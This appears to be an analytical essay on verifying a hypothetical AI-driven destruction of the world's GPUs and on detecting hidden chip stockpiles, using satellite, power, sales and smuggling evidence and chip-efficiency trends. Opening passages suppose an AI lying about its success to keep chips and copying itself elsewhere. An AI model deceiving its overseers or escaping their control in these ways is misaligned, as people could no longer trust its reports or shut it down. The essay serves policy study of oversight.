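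They would also have only the AI's word that the GPUs were gone, and that could be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the act missed some GPUs, and that an honest AI would notice and admit this 98% of the time. If everyone knew that the AI was honest, its report that it had finished would lower the chance that any remained from 20% to 0.5%. Now add a 10% chance that the AI is dishonest and would report success whatever had happened. The same report then lowers the chance only to 2.9%, and most of that comes from the possibility of a lie. Even 2.9% is optimistic, because it assumes that a dishonest AI is no more likely than an honest one to leave chips behind, and wanting to keep some for itself would be an obvious reason to lie.

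People could check the AI's log of melted chips against evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as production records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. If the log listed 16 million chips, about four million would be unaccounted for. A log of 20 million would be reassuring, but an error of 1% would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large data centre. The AI could also have read the same estimates and made its log match. Manufacturers could make this harder by sealing their lists of serial numbers on paper before the act, so that inspectors could compare them with the log afterwards.

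A second test would be to hide some chips on purpose. If people hid 300 chips around the world and the AI melted all of them, it probably wasn't missing many others, because an AI that missed 1% of hidden chips would have only about a 5% chance of finding all 300. But this would show only that the AI could find chips hidden about as well as the test ones, and a government that could put chips under a mountain would hide them better. It would also test the AI's competence more than its honesty, because an AI that was secretly keeping its own stockpile could still melt all 300 test chips.

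Inspectors could also visit a random sample of the places in the log and look for melted chips. That would show whether the log was correct, but not whether it was complete.

Offering money might turn up chips that inspectors couldn't find. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Scott Krueger suggests that governments buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. After a disabling act, they could offer $10 million for any working GPU. If nobody claimed the reward within a year, it would be reasonable to think that ordinary owners had none left. A government with 50,000 hidden chips wouldn't claim the reward, but a technician looking after them might.

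The AI itself also runs on chips, and people presumably know where those are, so they can switch the AI off and destroy the chips by hand. But they couldn't be sure that it hadn't copied itself somewhere else first. Even an AI with a limited goal might have done so, because it can contain parts whose goals aren't limited. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, which could always use another computer.

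All of these checks could be finished within a year or two. Their serious weakness is that they would catch an honest mistake much more reliably than a lie. But if an AI with machines in every building on Earth is lying to people, a hidden stock of chips is probably not the greatest danger they face. Permanent surveillance run by the same AI wouldn't help, since it could lie every year about what it saw. The difficulty of trusting the report is therefore a very good reason not to let an AI do this unless its makers have excellent grounds for trusting it, but a much weaker reason for permanent surveillance afterward.

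However thorough the machines are, they settle nothing about new GPUs if they leave the factories standing.

### Closing off new supply

Hidden chips are a lasting problem mainly because people can keep adding to them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs for inspectors: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure all new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips outside the system. If all new chips do go to monitored data centres, they write, "detection is needed only at agreement entry", because no more chips can reach a hidden facility after that.

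Next year's hidden stock is this year's, plus any chips that leak in, minus any that break. If none leak in, the stock can only shrink. An imperfect search still leaves some doubt, but the doubt no longer grows. In the ten-year example, completely closing off new supply would reduce the total risk from about 42% to 2.4%, which is the chance that a stock had survived the act. Nobody would need to search again.

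Closing off supply takes a lot of work. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making equipment leave the system, and would halt production at any factory whose output they couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts, and if it failed, governments could still stop all production. A disabling act that stopped production from the start would be simpler to police in one way, because there would be no legal chips to steal on the way to a data centre and no data centres to monitor.

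Whether one search is enough depends on what it looks for. Koopmanschap and Barten want to find every facility above the compute threshold, but they also expect the threshold to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose it falls from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 over ten years. Somebody with a secret stock of 5,000 would be no threat at first, so the original search could ignore them, but they would be above the threshold ten years later without acquiring any more chips. A one-time search therefore has to look for the amount that will be dangerous at the end of the period, and smaller stocks are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave ordinary consumer GPUs and CPUs out of their analysis. If those became good enough for a dangerous project, the supply of usable chips would never have been cut off.

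The commenter on *AI 2040* who expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years proposed cutting off the supply of chips. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing GPUs, the chip factories (fabs), the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the teams at the companies involved so that their shared knowledge would be lost. After that, governments would only have to make sure that nobody built new fabs or the equipment for them.

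The commenter thought that this would be much easier than policing research, which *AI 2040* partly relies on, because GPUs, fabs and lithography machines are physical objects, and the commenter had much more faith in governments' ability to control those. In the commenter's hypothetical example of policing research, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, and some academics notice that its AI seems to have become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress with its Indian counterparts, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the technique.

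Krueger had made a similar proposal that April, which he presents as a way to avoid surveillance. He thinks governments will drift towards spying on everyone if they do nothing while dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, but won't have to if they get rid of the chips and fabs soon, while there are few places to look. He concedes that the effort is "bound to miss something". He also expects it to work less well the longer governments wait, because there will be more advanced chips and the AI models that people can already run on them will be more powerful.

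Someone still has to watch permanently for new fabs, however. Krueger accepts that governments might have to keep former industry workers under surveillance to make sure they weren't setting up again in secret, but he says this wouldn't be anything like mass surveillance. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Several people had called *AI 2040* a "global panopticon" because it would have America and China track all AI chips so that neither could cheat on their deal. Alexander recalls a story, which he could no longer find, about a Washington insider who dealt with Silicon Valley. Whenever the insider suggested what he considered an obvious regulation, people from technology companies told him that only a world dictatorship could enforce it.

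Tracking chips would still be permanent surveillance, although it is much less intrusive than tracking people and so need not be oppressive.

Surveillance that depends on governments can also lapse. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson raises this worry about another part of *AI 2040*, under which America and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. He points out that presidents change and that the public may lose interest in a pause. He also argues that destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough without destroying the fabs.

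The same loss of interest could end the inspections in a world without fabs, but it would do less damage there. If the commenter's guess is right, governments would have 10 to 20 years to notice that the deal had collapsed and make a new one, whereas in a world full of working data centres they might have only months. Dismantling the industry would make any hidden chips more valuable, because nobody else would have any. But it also means that monitoring of production can fail for a few years without the whole act failing.

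Monitoring former employees is the most intrusive part of the scheme, but it may not need to be very intrusive. According to Krueger, no individual at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, has all the knowledge needed to make them, and only the company as a team can do it. One retired engineer therefore poses little danger. Governments would mainly need to notice if several hundred former employees went to work in the same place, and they could usually learn that from tax records without reading anyone's messages.

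## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

An empty search is stronger evidence that nothing is hidden when d, the chance that the search would have found a hidden stock if there were one, is higher. For AI chips, d depends mostly on how many are in one place. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws as much power as a small city, while one with 100 draws about as much as a medium-sized business with a lot of refrigerators.

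Searchers can look for the buildings, or they can use sales records and informants to work out where the chips went. Both methods get harder as the sites get smaller.

### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which their owner has to remove from the building. Epoch AI, which keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, looks for the cooling equipment in satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, this equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. A row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

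The cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much computing is inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

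In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 100,000 for Horinger.

None of these owners was trying to hide, and Epoch AI often had reports of where to look. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and then read that some were in Madison County. The researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. It would be much harder to search the whole world for a data centre that nobody had reported.

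### How the signals fade

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what searchers could see at sites of different sizes. The table mainly uses their figures, which are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment | What else draws similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large arrays of chillers or cooling towers | The biggest data centres, cryptocurrency mines and smelters |
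| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Several hundred to over a thousand data centres, plus paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Thousands of data centres, plus hotels and cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is conspicuous because it needs so much cooling for its size. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers next to a small building is unusual.

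A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents is small enough to use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. A drone would take sharper pictures than a satellite, but the units would still look like ordinary air conditioners.

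Power records alone also can't show that a customer is training AI. An electricity company would notice a steady 10 MW load, because AI data centres draw nearly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and many of them use power in much the same pattern. Searchers also need the electricity company's cooperation to get these records, whereas they can photograph a site by satellite without anyone's permission.

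Combining satellite images with power records helps most when each is already fairly good at finding sites. Suppose images reveal 70% of larger sites, power records reveal 60%, and the two methods are independent. Together they find 88%. If each finds only 10% of much smaller sites, together they find 19%. These rates are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic if the owner has tried to hide the site from both methods.

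Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspected underground site. They have to be close to the building, so they are nearly useless for searching a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites that nobody is hiding, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Searchers couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out with full confidence. They also say that there is little research on active concealment, so the upper end of this range is uncertain.

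These physical signals all come from running chips. Chips in storage use no power and give off no heat, so only records and informants can reveal them. Stored chips can't train anything until somebody installs them, and then the signals appear. A search soon after a disabling act could therefore miss a stockpile that a later search would find.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends heavily on a single program, by Joshua Clymer (2025), that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed every one below that size. The sample had only four below 10 MW, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

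Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites. If there were ten, a program that finds 90% of large sites would find them all about a third of the time. Since the largest site missed was 3.2 MW, the detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

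Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis of public sources, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But their description of how cooling equipment changes with size gives an independent reason to expect a limit near it.

False alarms also add to inspectors' work. If a country has a million buildings of roughly the right size and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have 10,000 extra buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter, and would want other evidence before anyone concluded that a building was a data centre.

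### Counting the chips

Searchers can also compare the number of chips they can account for with the number manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located only 15% of the total in identified facilities.

That 15% is now out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. By September 2026 the hub covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

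Most of the increase presumably came from looking at more places. Epoch AI prioritises big sites, mostly American ones, and has left many data centres below 100 MW uncatalogued. So the missing 54% is uncatalogued rather than hidden, and a government with access to power records and customs files could locate much more. But the interval is wide. Even though most owners aren't hiding their sites, the researchers can't say whether they have found a third of the world's capacity or three quarters.

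It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are, because a few companies buy most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates start from chip makers' reported revenue, then divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. This method identifies the companies that own the chips but not the chips' locations.

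Koopmanschap and Barten count 4.5 million chips as untraced. Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to others, including many smaller companies whose names are known. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

That million is a very rough number. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers found that they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This one mistake had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire remainder. (Epoch AI's totals are in H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million is probably a measure of capacity too, although Koopmanschap and Barten call it a number of chips.)

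The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) Epoch AI's estimate that the peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If growth was steady, the total rose from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by the middle of 2026. The capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold, because the newest chips are particularly good at running them. A hidden stock of new chips could therefore be more useful than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

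### Chips that went missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can drop out of the records while a powerful government is trying to control them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and about a third of China's.

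The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second uses the number of sellers on the Chinese black market and how much each one handles, and gives about 700,000.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had yet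 to rule on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. But if investigators had missed either case, the known total would have been little more than half as large.

Other estimates have similarly wide ranges. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is good evidence of irregular trade, but it doesn't show which building the servers are in now. Catching smugglers hasn't ended the trade either. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted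 Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

Smuggled chips are missing from official records, but many may be running in ordinary data centres that are visible in satellite images. To estimate how many chips are physically hidden, searchers would need to compare the capacity of all the buildings they can find with the number of chips that ought to exist, and neither figure is precise enough.

Estimates for China show how imprecise the second figure can be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague of its author also got 2.8 million by starting from how much computing China's AI services need. According to ChinaTalk, the services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and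 the 2.8 million figure depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any one time. If the true share is 30%, the total is 1.9 million, and if it is 10%, the total is 5.6 million. This uncertainty is many times larger than 100,000, so someone could hide that many within it.

### People who know

Somebody has to buy the chips for a secret site, put up the building, connect the power and replace broken parts. Suppose each person who knows about the site has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If 300 people know, there is a 95% chance that at least one will report it within a year. If only five know, the chance is about 5%. Informants, like satellites, are therefore much more useful for finding large sites.

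Purchase records are also scarcer for small buyers, because they attract less attention from journalists and analysts than a company spending billions. Informants still have a great advantage over satellites because they can reveal chips that aren't running.

The 1% is invented, and the real figure would vary enormously between countries. An engineer at a private company who could collect a reward and keep their freedom might well come forward, but one at a military site in a dictatorship would risk far more.

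### Data centres on the sea floor

Underwater data centres already exist, so a government might wonder whether a rival could hide a large one. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates capsules commercially off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether somebody could train a frontier AI model in an underwater data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

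They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common faults require somebody to unplug, clean or replace a part, which operators of today's capsules can't do without bringing the whole capsule up. A rich and determined state could get round this with a great deal of spare equipment, but that would take a lot of money and time, and the state would do it only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

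Once such a site was running, it would be hard to find. Its heat would rarely show at the surface. Listening devices would have to be fairly close to detect it, and they would pick up similar sounds from ships and wind farms. Construction would be much easier to notice, because satellites can follow the ships that lay submarine cables. There are only about 60 of these ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a site like this needs. Ships would probably also return repeatedly to make repairs.

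Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier to set up and maintain than underwater sites, so they consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to break an agreement.

They also point out that cable-laying leaves nothing distinctive to find if it was finished before monitoring began. On land, old satellite images could partly make up for a late start. Epoch AI already uses free archive images to date ground clearing at known sites, and searchers could use the same archive to look for unexplained construction.

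### Training across many small sites

Scattered stocks of chips could still be dangerous, because developers can train one AI model across several sites that exchange data over the internet. Each site could then be too small to recognise in satellite images.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that distributed training could undermine every compute threshold governments have adopted and every proposed one he considers. He concludes that existing technical countermeasures aren't enough to detect it. Monitoring internet traffic, for instance, would help very little. But he thinks governments could detect it by combining a register of chips with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

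How well detection would work depends on who is hiding the chips. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states. He rates the effectiveness of a chip register with location checks as high against private groups and medium against states, and that of inspections as medium against both. He writes that no single measure would defeat a determined state.

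The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, was more optimistic in a summary published a month earlier. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that anybody could keep such an operation secret. It refers to technicians visiting each of tens of thousands of sites, whereas the full paper mentions hundreds or thousands. Fewer sites would mean fewer people who might talk, but a thousand small sites could still easily involve several hundred people. Spreading the chips out therefore gives up much of the secrecy that each small site has on its own.

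MIRI's confidence also depends on governments locating and tracking a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins. That assumes much of the answer to whether a search can find those chips. MIRI's argument is stronger as a claim about what would happen after a successful search than as evidence that the search would succeed.

Nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way. The largest published run that Rahman discusses used about a hundredth of the computing power he expects to be feasible, so his results for bigger runs are extrapolations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

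### Following chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is easier to start than searching for hidden buildings, because inspectors begin with a few known factories rather than millions of candidate buildings. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies' sites can record a chip before anyone can hide it.

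A search that can find a data centre with 10,000 chips may miss one with 100, but inspectors can record each chip individually whether it is going to a huge data centre or a small one. Theft becomes a bigger worry if a few hundred chips are enough to be dangerous, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size at which tracking stops working. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. If weaker chips become dangerous, secret factories may become feasible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres searchers would be looking for by then.

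Future chips could also help to prove where they are. Rahman describes a scheme in which a server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 km from the server. If many chips stopped replying, inspectors would know something was wrong.

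For chips bought before tracking began, nobody recorded each one's journey from the factory, and most can't be retrofitted with a reliable way to report their location. Rahman expects this gap to last for the rest of the chips' useful lives.

For a disabling act, that gap covers nearly everything the search has to find. Unless governments had started tracking chips beforehand, every chip that existed on the day of the act would be one of these older chips.

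Starting to track new chips early would help a good deal. If governments began a year before the act and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of the world's capacity would be on record by the time of the act. If they began two years before, it would be 85%. The unrecorded capacity would stop growing once tracking began, but it would shrink only as chips broke.

### How much a good search could miss

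Sales records give a loose upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for were about 5% of the world's stock at the time. If that share has stayed the same, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for by mid-2026.

A million hidden chips couldn't plausibly be running at one secret site. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about a million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of computing equipment, and it is too large to overlook. The hidden chips would have to be in storage or spread over many sites.

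Many sites would be hard to keep completely secret. Suppose searchers have a 50% chance of finding any one hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If there were ten such sites, the chance of missing all of them would be only about 0.1%. If there were a hundred, searchers would miss about fifty, leaving half a million H100-equivalents hidden, but finding the other fifty would show everyone that there was a problem. An empty search is therefore far better evidence against a large network than against one site. This is less true if one government has hidden all the sites equally well, because a search that misses the first will probably miss the others.

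If a very good search found nothing, the most worrying possibility would be one or a few well-hidden sites with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents each, or perhaps 100,000 if a capable state had prepared for years. There could also be chips in storage, and stocks of a few hundred or a thousand that no search could be expected to find. How dangerous these would be depends on how long the chips last and how little computing a dangerous AI needs. A stock of 100,000 would be about 0.3% of the world's capacity in mid-2026, so searchers could find more than 99% of all AI chips and still miss a stock as large as the one at Huawei's data centre in Horinger.

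## How long a missed stockpile stays dangerous and how fast chips could be made again

How much a missed stockpile matters depends on what its chips can do before they wear out, and on whether anybody can make more.

In theory, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers normally use for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it got about 38% of the theoretical maximum, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. A fair round number is therefore 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, and a training run that needs C operations takes N chips

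C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 29 days. With 1,000 it takes about 290 days, and with 100 about 8 years.

Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous AI. Four of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a stated size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The largest runs so far have probably exceeded 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

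| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Within a year, a stock of 100,000 could exceed any of these limits, while a stock of 100 could exceed only the strictest one.

But the owner of a small stock might not need to train a model from scratch, because melting the chips doesn't erase the disks that hold existing AI models, and anyone with a copy could train it further. The proposal with the strictest limit also bans further training above 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could perform in 29 days. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* worried that new techniques could make already-downloaded models too dangerous. If so, even a small stock would matter from the first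 day, though how much would depend on how close those models already were to being dangerous.

### How fast the requirement falls

The table assumes that training methods never improve. If they become three times more efficient each year, after four years the same result takes 1/81 as many operations. The 100 chips that would have needed 8 years for the 10^25 run could then match its result in about 36 days.

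A threefold gain in efficiency each year is close to a well-known 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that estimate with three others and gets a gain of about 2.5 times a year. After four years at that rate, the 100 chips would need about 73 days. The paper's range is about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, so they could need anywhere from 18 months to less than a day.

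Half the weight in Tadepalli's average goes to the cost of running AI models rather than training them. His three estimates for training average only about twice a year, and one of those is for image recognition. At that rate the 100 chips would need about 200 days.

Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about 9× a year among the models with the best methods, with a range of 3× to 40×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate, getting 16× or 60× a year from the same data, depending on how it combines results across capability levels.

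If the compute needed for training fell tenfold each year, then after four years 100 chips could finish the 10^25 run in seven hours. That rate is unlikely to continue in a world without chips. MIRI's estimate is for how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Developers can match one with less compute partly by training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of the original training compute. After a disabling act, a hidden project would be trying to build something nobody had built before, so it would have no larger model to copy.

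### Why progress might slow down after the act

All these rates come from years when developers used more and more computing. A disabling act would end that growth, and there is some evidence that progress in methods would slow too.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way explained less than a tenfold gain.

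Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more when developers use more computing. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amounts of computing used in 2023 and estimated that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that growth in computing, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the progress. Tadepalli estimates that the gains that don't depend on scale are only about 9% a year.

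On the day of the act, the hidden project would already have the Transformer and everything else in the published papers. But it would struggle to discover the next improvement of this kind, because the benefit might not show up in the small experiments it could run.

Epoch AI is cautious about these results because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Some work on data could continue after the act, since people can write and correct examples without AI chips. But developers now use AI models to produce much of their training data, which would be difficult without those chips.

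*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of computing halves the growth of AI's capabilities. Taken literally, this means progress would stop if computing stopped growing. In its *Plan A* follow-up post, the AI Futures Project estimates a less extreme effect, with a tenfold cut in research computing making an AI-driven burst of progress about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8).

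If the same sixfold slowdown applied to training methods, their improvement would fall from 2.5 times a year to about 1.17 times. After four years of this slower progress, the 100 chips would still need more than four years for the 10^25 run, rather than 73 days. An act that destroyed 99% of the chips might slow progress even more, although nobody has tested the estimate on such a loss.

The next table shows how much time would have to pass before each stock could do the work of a 10^27 run within a year. It doesn't account for wear on the chips.

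| Hidden H100s | Methods improve 2.5-fold a year | Methods improve 1.17-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years | 43 years |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 13 years |
| 100,000 | No wait | No wait |

If progress continues at the old rate, finding the small stocks is urgent. If progress slows this much, people have decades to deal with a stock of 1,000 chips. A stock of 100,000 is dangerous from the start in either case.

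The slowdown could be even sharper if, as Gwern argued, researchers make progress by training many models. Suppose costs halve each time the total number of models ever trained doubles, and that total has been doubling every 16 months. If the act cut the number of models trained per month to a twentieth of what it was the day before, the next doubling would take about 38 years. Gwern also expected costs to level off eventually, and compared them to the price of Ford pickup trucks, which nobody expects to fall to $1 however many Ford makes.

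Another commenter on *AI 2040* thought that researchers would probably find a fundamentally more efficient way for machines to learn that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Destroying data centres would do little to delay this if the idea came from working on small problems. Someone replied that about 90% of progress comes from scale, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' results. But those results describe past improvements to neural networks, so they are weak evidence about a completely different method.

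The human brain gives some idea of how far the requirement could fall. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 6 × 10^23 over 20 years of growing up. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, 100 H100s could perform that many operations in about six months. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, so this shows only that small stocks of chips could conceivably become dangerous.

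A hidden project could also use its chips to run AI researchers and speed up its own research. Tadepalli models AI progress with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to do more and more research. His central estimate barely meets the second condition, because each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if the figure is above 2. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which a hidden project would be very short of, so it probably overstates such a project's prospects.

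### Old chips wear out

Hidden chips would also break, and after a disabling act their owner couldn't buy new ones. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use and that this would badly hurt a covert project.

Estimates of how fast AI hardware fails vary a lot. During 54 days of training, Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 GPU memory failures, which TrendForce converts to a failure rate of about 9% a year. IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the faults needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If nobody could repair anything, a cluster failing at IBM's rates would lose between 22% and 46% of its hardware each year.

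Some older machines lasted well. Summit, an American supercomputer, used more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and the blogger Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to replace them all. He also mentions a claim that an academic cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years.

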